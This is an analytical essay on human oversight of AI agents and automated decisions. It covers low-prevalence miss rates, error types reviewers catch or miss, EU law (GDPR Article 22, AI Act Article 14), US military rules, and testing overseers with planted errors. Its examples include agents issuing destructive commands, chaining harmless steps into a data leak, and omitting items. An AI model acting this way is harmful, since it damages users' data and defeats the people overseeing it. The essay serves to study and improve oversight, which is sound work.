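People become more reluctant to report something when it is rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also appeared in later experiments, even when people could look for as long as they liked and had to reject each image themselves, much as an approver has to answer each request.

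Trained professionals show the effect as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. They missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

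The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in the clinic (20 per cent) than in the laboratory (27 per cent), though that difference could be chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists' threshold seems to have moved, but they may also have been slightly worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic. However, pooling readers with different thresholds can also lower d′, and the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers.

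A larger body of evidence points mainly to a shift in the threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one (the criterion) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers were not detectably different from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

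Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that they were right to report nothing. An approver may get similar feedback each time a command runs without trouble, but approving commands isn't a visual search, so the effect could differ.

Detection also depends on how rare each particular target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of people searching for 78 illegal items in a game. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An AI agent can go wrong in many ways, so a particular fault may be far rarer than faults in general.

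### Attempts to reduce the effect

Making people search more thoroughly has proved difficult. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, such as showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at or making them wait before answering. Filming people improved their overall detection but didn't reduce the effect of rarity.

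Adding more targets works better. In a study by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added either 50 displays with known targets or a block in which half the displays had one, and gave feedback on the additions. In later experiments, the additions mainly helped participants find targets that resembled the added ones. If the same holds for overseeing agents, planting dangerous deletion commands might help a developer notice deletions but not a misread price.

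Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Some misses are easier to correct than others. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses of rare targets came from hasty answers, which people corrected when given the chance. Giving approvers a few seconds to undo a click might therefore prevent some harm. It would help less with lapses of attention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues consider the main cause of such misses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026).

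### Sorting errors by what reveals them

A reviewer's d′ varies with the type of error. A developer may easily recognise a command that wipes a disk but be unable to tell a false figure from a true one, because the two errors leave different evidence.

| Kind of error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly destructive command | The agent tries to delete the user's whole home folder | The text of the command |
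| Action harmful only in context | The agent restarts a server during a product launch | Knowledge of the situation |
| Plausible false statement | The agent reports that a contract ends in May, when it ends in March | The contract |
| Omission | The agent's list of unpaid invoices lacks three of them | A separate record of all invoices |
| Harmless steps that add up to harm | The agent copies customer records to a folder, then later makes the folder public | The steps seen together |

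Detecting a visibly destructive command takes only attention, but even attentive people miss things in plain sight. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that people looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5 to 10 per cent of targets. They cite earlier work in which these misses were largely random, so that missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again. If so, a second look would reduce a miss rate of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but it wouldn't help someone who had stopped reading the commands.

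**Actions harmful only in context.** A second look also helps little if the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function divided an annual insurance premium by 365 when it should have used the actual number of days in the year. Nothing in the code would look wrong, but for 100 days of cover in a leap year, at £1,200 a year, the function would charge £328.77 instead of £327.87.

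The AI reviewers' catch rate on such errors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how visible the error was in the code itself. In all five reviews of a function that estimated interest rates, the AI questioned an assumption about sorting, missed that the function used the wrong method and declared the code correct. A person who knows the field might do much better, but the experiment didn't test people. People can fail to use what they know, too. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, most participants didn't notice that the agent had assumed they lived out of state.

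**Plausible false statements** commonly include code that runs but gives wrong results. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers left most such faults unfixed when a built-in check had missed them. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied what happens when tests do expose the fault. Their system introduced a small bug into correct AI-written code before showing it to students. The 917 students edited this code directly more often, and succeeded on their next attempt more often, than when the failure came from their own prompt. The students already knew from the failing tests that something was wrong, so the study shows that they could repair a fault but doesn't show that they would have noticed it without the tests.

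Professionals may look longer at code labelled as AI-generated without reading it more thoroughly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. Humans had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60 per cent longer looking at those parts, yet their eye movements showed no sign of closer inspection. The researchers didn't count how many faults people found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

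Large volumes of code make careful review harder still. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code. More faults don't necessarily get through as a result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined code changes at a company that wanted its developers to double their output. Developers followed their AI-written changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, but they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The comparison leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

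Omissions are hard to notice because a missing item leaves nothing on the screen to arouse suspicion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have an agent find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. Only one of ten attempts produced the right list. In most of the others, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's examples of appetisers, although the section's heading was visible. One participant noticed an error but considered it acceptable. Someone who checks only the recipes on the list can confirm that each contains tuna but can't tell how many are missing.

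The experiments described so far tested single actions or finished work, so they don't show how often people catch harmless steps that add up to harm. Signal detection theory suggests that reviewing one step at a time would work badly. Suppose a harmful series has 25 steps, each with a d′ of 0.3, and each step provides independent evidence. A reviewer who judges every step separately, with 1 per cent false stops per step, will stop 42 per cent of harmful series but also 22 per cent of harmless ones. A reviewer who combines the evidence has a d′ of 0.3 × √25 = 1.5, and could stop 77 per cent of harmful series while still stopping 22 per cent of harmless ones.

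To combine the evidence, the reviewer needs a record of the earlier steps. Only 20 per cent of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### When the system knows more than the overseer

An overseer may also object to a correct answer because of their own mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with solutions by the experts who had supplied the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, the model's answers proved right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty marking in leading physics tests when experts regraded the answers.

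Suppose an expert gets 90 of 100 calculations right and a model gets 98 right, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree about 12 times, and the model will be right in about 10 of those cases. An expert who rejects every answer that differs from their own will catch both of the model's errors, but will also reject about five correct answers for each error caught.

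Disagreements between the model and the expert are still useful if they lead people to recheck, as the physicists did. But when the two agree, nobody has that reason to recheck, so shared errors can go unnoticed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

Deferring to the better system isn't safe either. Without web access, Astra wrongly dismissed two of the problems as impossible. A system's remaining errors may also become harder to see as it improves. Some of the weaker models used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem, which an expert could easily spot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes, which Chandra and colleagues describe as subtle.

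Even so, an overseer doesn't always need to match the system's ability to catch its mistakes. Opus once took starting data from a published paper although the problem specified different data. Somebody who couldn't do the physics might have caught this by comparing the data Opus used with the data in the problem.

Experts are already in this position when they judge AI reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one scientist said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which an AI had found a possible error. Another thought an AI's criticism seemed correct but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. A third used Claude Code, itself an AI agent, to check an AI reviewer's point.

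### When checking is easier than producing

A less able overseer can reliably check work if checking is much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Computer-checked proofs offer the same advantage. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It checks the last step as strictly as the first, however rare errors are, so people can trust a proof they couldn't have found or even followed. In September 2026, OpenAI released a formal proof with its AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Chandra and colleagues note that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal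 mathematical expertise.

But the program checks the proof only against the statement it was given. If that statement leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, a valid proof may establish something other than what people wanted to know. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the only way to check is to repeat the work. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* is to find the size of certain disturbances in a fluid flowing over a plate, and the expected method is a three-dimensional simulation. The answer is a single number, but an overseer who doesn't already know it would have to run a simulation too. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, points out that even a matching number doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it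 is valid.

Many tasks combine parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. If an agent prepares a company's tax return, an accountant can quickly confirm that the figures add up and the payment is going to the tax office. But the accountant may have to go through the company's records again to find out whether the agent missed a tax relief.

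## Do laws and military rules ask for presence or for effectiveness?

A law on human oversight can require a person to take part in a decision or to be able to catch mistakes. The European Union has a law of each kind. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and gives people a right concerning automated decisions. Its AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and requires that people can effectively oversee the riskier ones.

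### Decisions that are "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan would usually count. But because of the word "solely", if a clerk signed the refusal, the bank can argue that a person took part and Article 22 doesn't apply.

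The right also has exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Regulators and courts have read more into Article 22 than its wording suggests. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, stated that human involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The test was whether someone reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it. The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Baum and Laux note, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This applies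 where lenders draw strongly on the score, so having a clerk at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22.

The UK has since put the stricter reading into its own law. Its rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* gives the same definition for the general rules. Under that definition, a bank whose clerk signs every decision without reading it would find it harder to claim that a person had decided.

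But the same reform made it easier to automate decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the UK replaced a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. More decisions may therefore count as solely automated, but the law also allows more of them.

"Meaningful" is a better test than "solely", but people can have the discretion to alter a decision without using it. The Polish job centre clerks could change the computer's profile and did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. A court would need to know why they changed so few before it could call their involvement meaningful.

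The EU may also amend Article 22. The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to drop the change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own.

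### What the AI Act wants overseers to be able to do

In the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. These include many systems used for hiring, credit and border control. A coding agent that writes ordinary business software probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the agent incidents described earlier.

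Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These abilities roughly match the factors that determine whether people catch harmful actions.

| Overseers must be able to | Factor | What the list leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Information, detectability | What share of faults they notice |
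| Remain aware of automation bias | Detectability | Whether being aware changes what they decide |
| Interpret the output correctly | Information | Whether they have evidence from outside the system |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority | Whether doing so gets them into trouble |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Authority, time | Whether they can do it before the harm happens |

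The requirement of a safe state is a good one because it rules out a stop button that interrupts a password change halfway, as in the earlier example.

Time gets the least attention. Someone can't "duly monitor" a system without enough of it, but the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, or how fast. The European Commission's *Article 26* helps a little by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include time, and a target like NaviHealth's, which allowed staff to depart from the algorithm by only 1 per cent, would be hard to reconcile with authority. Still, Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, and it doesn't specify whether a reviewer with 15 seconds per case has enough support.

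The provision on automation bias is also weak, because people can know about a bias and still act on it. The students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after learning about automation bias.

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, the Act forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Requiring separate confirmation should help by preventing one reviewer from simply copying the other, but the same blurred photograph can still mislead both. The rule also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law deems the requirement disproportionate.

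None of these provisions sets a catch rate or a limit on false stops. This is defensible, because no single number would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device, and Article 14 ties oversight to each system's risks, autonomy and context. Baum and Laux also point out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". But without some measure, a company can satisfy the list on paper by writing a manual, installing a stop button and running a training course. It is left to compliance tests to check whether the company's overseers stop anything, and the Act leaves much of the detail of those tests to technical standards.

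### When the duty begins

Those standards are late, which is one reason the duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delayed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14.

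Many systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The company can keep selling new copies of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. A job centre could therefore run an old sorting program until then without meeting Article 14.

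The amendments also softened a broader duty on "AI literacy". Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

### Can a monitor protect people better than an approver?

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 requires a human to be present, while Article 14 requires the human to be effective. Someone who approves everything without reading it can satisfy Article 22. A person on the loop who is prepared to watch the system and step in may therefore protect people better than the approver Article 22 seems to require.

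Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans, 50 of them wrongly. In one arrangement, a clerk spends 20 seconds on each refusal before signing it and catches 5 of the 50 mistakes. In another, the bank holds every refusal for a day and then sends it automatically unless an analyst stops it. During that day, the analyst picks out the 100 most doubtful cases and spends 200 seconds on each. If those cases include 30 of the mistakes, an analyst who recognises 80 per cent of them catches 24. Both arrangements take about five and a half hours of work.

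The argument works only if the analyst can tell better than chance which cases are doubtful. If the mistakes were spread evenly, 100 cases would contain only 5 of them, and the analyst would catch 4, one fewer than the clerk.

Article 22 gives the bank an incentive to choose the clerk. In the second arrangement, nobody reviews 900 of the refusals, so they are solely automated and the bank needs one of the article's exceptions. In the first, the clerk signs every refusal, so the bank can at least argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. A regulator who follows the ICO's guidance might reject that argument, but would first have to find out how the clerk works.

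A bank could also use both people. Where the approver is the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux suggest adding independent reviewers who look for patterns across many decisions or check that the organisation follows its own rules. Such a reviewer could notice that the clerk had signed 400 refusals in a row.

### Green's case against requiring a human

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

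Green found two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and often can't tell which is which. Baum and Laux cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which giving people algorithmic risk assessments sometimes made their decisions worse or less fair. Requiring "meaningful" input doesn't solve this problem if nobody knows how to get it.

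The second flaw is that a human oversight rule can make a bad algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about its software by saying an official always has the final word. If the official can't correct the software, the rule gives the public false reassurance. The rule also lets the agency and the vendor pass responsibility to frontline staff, just as the person nearest to an accident often gets the blame.

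Green proposes instead to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. Under this rule, before using its profiling software, the Polish labour ministry would have had to show that clerks could recognise wrong profiles and would change them.

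The proposal is persuasive for decisions that can take away people's benefits or liberty. But applying it to every piece of software would be expensive, and evidence from a trial may not hold once staff have used a system for a year. It also risks an unfair comparison. If the alternative is an official who decides alone, nobody may have tested that official's error rate, so an agency could reject an imperfect but better arrangement because only the new one had to be tested.

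### Reasons to require a person anyway

A legislator might accept all of Green's evidence and still want a human in the decision, for reasons that don't depend on catching errors.

One reason to require a human decision-maker is dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, links Article 22 to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, something is wrong with a machine deciding who loses their home, even if it never makes a mistake, because nobody has considered the person affected. But the argument can't justify having a human approve decisions without considering them. If Cigna's doctors did spend 1.2 seconds on a claim, none of them had considered the patient. A rule based on dignity would need to protect the time and attention someone gives each case.

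Another reason to involve a human is that people who believe a decision is wrong can appeal and describe circumstances that the software's questions didn't cover, such as homelessness, which the Polish questionnaire left out. This is a strong reason to have someone available after a decision, and that person has a specific complaint and new evidence to examine, which a routine approver doesn't. However, few people appeal, so a right of appeal can't replace finding errors before they do harm.

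The third reason is accountability, which is why DKI APCSS defends naming a responsible person. A legal duty to name someone makes it harder for an organisation to blame its software.

Green's criticism still holds, because these replies show that a law can have purposes other than accuracy, but none shows that requiring a human makes decisions more accurate. A legislator who wants to protect dignity or guarantee a fair appeal should write a rule that does so, and shouldn't cite that rule as evidence that the system is safe.

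### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The same choice arises in military rules, where there may be only seconds to decide. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, will arrive in 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, a person who must approve each interception has less than 7 seconds for each. The commander may exercise better judgment an hour earlier, when deciding whether to switch the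 system on, what it may fire at and for how long. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is anticipatory control.

Other parts of the directive come closer to requiring effectiveness. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear ways to activate and deactivate it. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases.

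The word "appropriate" still sets no minimum level of judgment. This flexibility lets the military skip a useless approval step when defending against incoming missiles, but outsiders can't easily tell when a commander has exercised too little judgment. A rule that required a human to approve every shot would be easier to check but, in some situations, worse at preventing mistakes.

### What the United States and China agreed

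International promises are even vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

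An earlier promise was narrower and did appear in writing. According to a November 2024 White House statement on their meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only one rare decision, but it clearly identifies that decision.

Even if it were put in writing, the promise that Bessent described would require only a human's presence. An officer who approves every target on a list is "involved". "Control" suggests a stricter standard, but neither government has explained what would count as losing control. Each would also struggle to verify the other's compliance, because a log shows the same approval whether or not the officer was paying attention.

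### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how little we can learn about the quality of oversight from knowing that a human made the final decision. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

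Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

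A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each target, and planners may have prepared many targets long before the war.

The reported causes would also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, an attentive officer with plenty of time could still have approved the strike, unless someone gave them newer evidence. If people ignored warnings, the organisation had the evidence but responded to it poorly. If staff relied too heavily on AI, they may have had the evidence and the authority to refuse but not looked closely enough. Directive 3000.09 may have little bearing here, because it governs weapons that select or attack targets, whereas Maven helps people choose them.

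## How could oversight be described and tested instead?

Several groups of researchers have proposed describing oversight by the conditions an overseer works under, because a record of an officer's approval doesn't show whether the officer had current intelligence, enough time or the freedom to refuse. Their lists of conditions overlap a good deal. A company could measure most of these conditions, report them on one page and test whether its overseers catch problems.

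### Conditions in place of positions

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich made one of these proposals in 2018, in the special issue on levels of automation that opened with Kaber's paper. They wanted designers to start from how a person and a machine depend on each other in a shared task, and named three requirements. Observability means the person can see the machine's state and what it is doing. Predictability means the person can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means the person can change what it does. A coding agent with a live log and a working stop button is observable and directable, but it isn't predictable if it sometimes deletes files while correcting a spelling mistake.

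Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has four things:

- Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it through.
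- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

An overseer whose stop button doesn't work has only a "pseudo-option", not causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack self-control in this sense if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A manager who checks a hiring system for unfairness but whose main job is to interview only the best candidates may lack fitting intentions, because the two duties conflict.

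On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A company therefore can't fairly hold an overseer responsible for harm if it gave them no real way to stop the system. Elish makes a similar complaint about operators who take the blame for other people's designs.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues also covers the organisation around the overseer. It separates the task that people and the AI system perform from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a developer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy over months, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain it. Within each layer, monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer detects and correctly interprets it. Intervening works only if the overseer can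 act and a suitable action is feasible. These five preconditions closely match the steps from evidence to a working stop described earlier.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that the two official overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. The exercise shows that the template can expose a gap on paper, but it didn't measure whether filling it in helps overseers catch more errors.

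The table compares these proposals with the four components of oversight that Passi and Singh propose.

| What the overseer needs | Johnson and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Passi and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To know what is happening | Observability | Epistemic access | Information that is available, detected and interpreted | Knowledge and observation |
| To anticipate what comes next | Predictability | Part of epistemic access | Part of interpretation | Part of knowledge |
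| To change it | Directability | Causal power | Ability to act, and a feasible action | Control |
| To act in time | Not separate | Not separate | Part of availability and feasibility | Timely intervention |
| To stay attentive and want to act | Not separate | Self-control and fitting intentions | Part of detection and ability to act | Not separate |

All four require information and a way to act on it, and none includes whether the person is in the loop or on it. Their differences are also useful. Predictability deserves its own entry for agents, because a developer who approves a plan is relying on the agent to follow it. Time deserves one too, because an overseer with all the right knowledge and a working button can still be two seconds late. Sterz and colleagues instead treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions. They also include intentions, which the engineering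 lists omit, and Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can influence intentions by making oversight a more satisfying job.

Under what Zhu and Cai call "justified delegation", a company would let an agent do more only where there is evidence that people can trace its actions, limit its authority, detect its failures, recover safely and keep suitable control. Listing recovery separately matters because overseers will miss some errors under any arrangement.

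The conditions need numbers, because otherwise a company can simply assert that it meets them, as it can with the labels. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as "sufficient" knowledge, deliberately leave the word vague so that it fits different settings, and don't try to settle how much is enough. This knowledge also includes knowing about the risk itself, which is most of what anyone would want to find out by testing. A hotel manager could claim that the accounts clerk has epistemic access as easily as claim that the clerk is in the loop.

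### A one-page profile

Suppose a furniture maker and a hotel group both use an AI agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a payment, which an accounts clerk must approve before any money is sent. Both companies can truthfully say that they have a human in the loop. The table profiles each arrangement, using invented figures.

| Entry | Measure | Furniture maker | Hotel group |
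|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Payments a day, and the time the clerk has for them | 60 in 3 hours | 400 in 4 hours |
| Time margin | Time available for each payment, minus the time a proper check takes | 180 − 90 = +90 seconds | 36 − 150 = −114 seconds |
| Information and its source | What the clerk sees, and where it comes from | The invoice, order and delivery note, which ordinary software fetches from company records | The agent's summary |
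| Authority | What a refusal costs the clerk | One click | A written explanation, and possibly part of a bonus for prompt payment |
| Reversibility | Share of misdirected payments the company gets back | 50%, because payments to new accounts wait a day while the supplier confirms | Almost none |
| Catch rate, wrong amount | Planted errors stopped | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Catch rate, fraudster's bank account | Planted errors stopped | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
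| Catch rate, overlooked invoice | Planted errors stopped | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| False stops | Share of sound payments refused | 2% | 0.5% |
| No response | What happens to a request that nobody answers | It waits, and a colleague receives it the next morning | It waits until evening, when the clerk clears the queue with an "approve all" button |

If fraudsters redirected 100 payments at each company, the furniture maker's clerk would miss about 20 and the company would recover half of those, so it would lose about 10 payments. The hotel group would lose about 94. But the hotel group's clerk wrongly refuses a smaller share of legitimate payments, so a manager who heard only suppliers' complaints might think it had the better system.

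The separate entries also show what to fix. A proper check takes longer at the hotel group because the clerk must look up each order in another program. Hiring a second clerk would double the time for each payment to 72 seconds, still less than half the time a check needs. Showing the supplier's usual account number beside the new one would probably help more, at almost no cost. Neither company's clerk can catch an invoice the agent overlooked, so both companies need a separate list of the invoices they receive.

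Combining the entries into one score would hide this, because a low rate of false stops could offset a catch rate of 6 per cent. One profile may not be enough either. If the hotel group pays 900 invoices on the last day of the month, that day needs its own column.

Airport security regulators already limit one of these entries. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, and that little is known about how performance changes over a session. The 20-minute limit may be wrong, but the rule shows that a regulator can restrict an overseer's workload as well as require an overseer.

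### Planting known errors

Most of the profile comes from watching the clerks work and reading the software's settings. Catch rates are harder to measure because real errors are rare and nobody has a list of the ones that got through. The usual solution is to add known errors, called seeded faults, to the overseer's normal work. Anthropic used this method in an experiment where each of 1,053 testers encountered one dangerous command.

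Airports have done this routinely for many years. Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport can't judge its staff by the real ones they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain that the software typically does this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether it was projected. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

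Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projected threats, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. To test whether the scores measure anything real, they compared them with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also found more of the smuggled items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

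However, screeners stopped 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected ones. An airport can therefore use projected threats to compare screeners or to notice that performance is slipping, but it shouldn't assume that a screener who scores 90 per cent would find 90 per cent of real bombs.

A company could test its payment clerks in much the same way. Software would occasionally replace the account number in a payment request with a false one, record the clerk's answer and then show the correct request, so no false payment could go out even if the clerk approved it. To run the equivalent of a covert test, the company could email the agent a fraudulent invoice and see whether anything in the process stopped the payment. Someone would stand by to cancel the payment if nothing did.

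Planting errors raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find more of something when it is less rare. Airports add threats partly for this reason, to keep screeners alert. But a catch rate measured while a company is planting errors may hold only as long as the planting continues.

### How many planted errors are enough?

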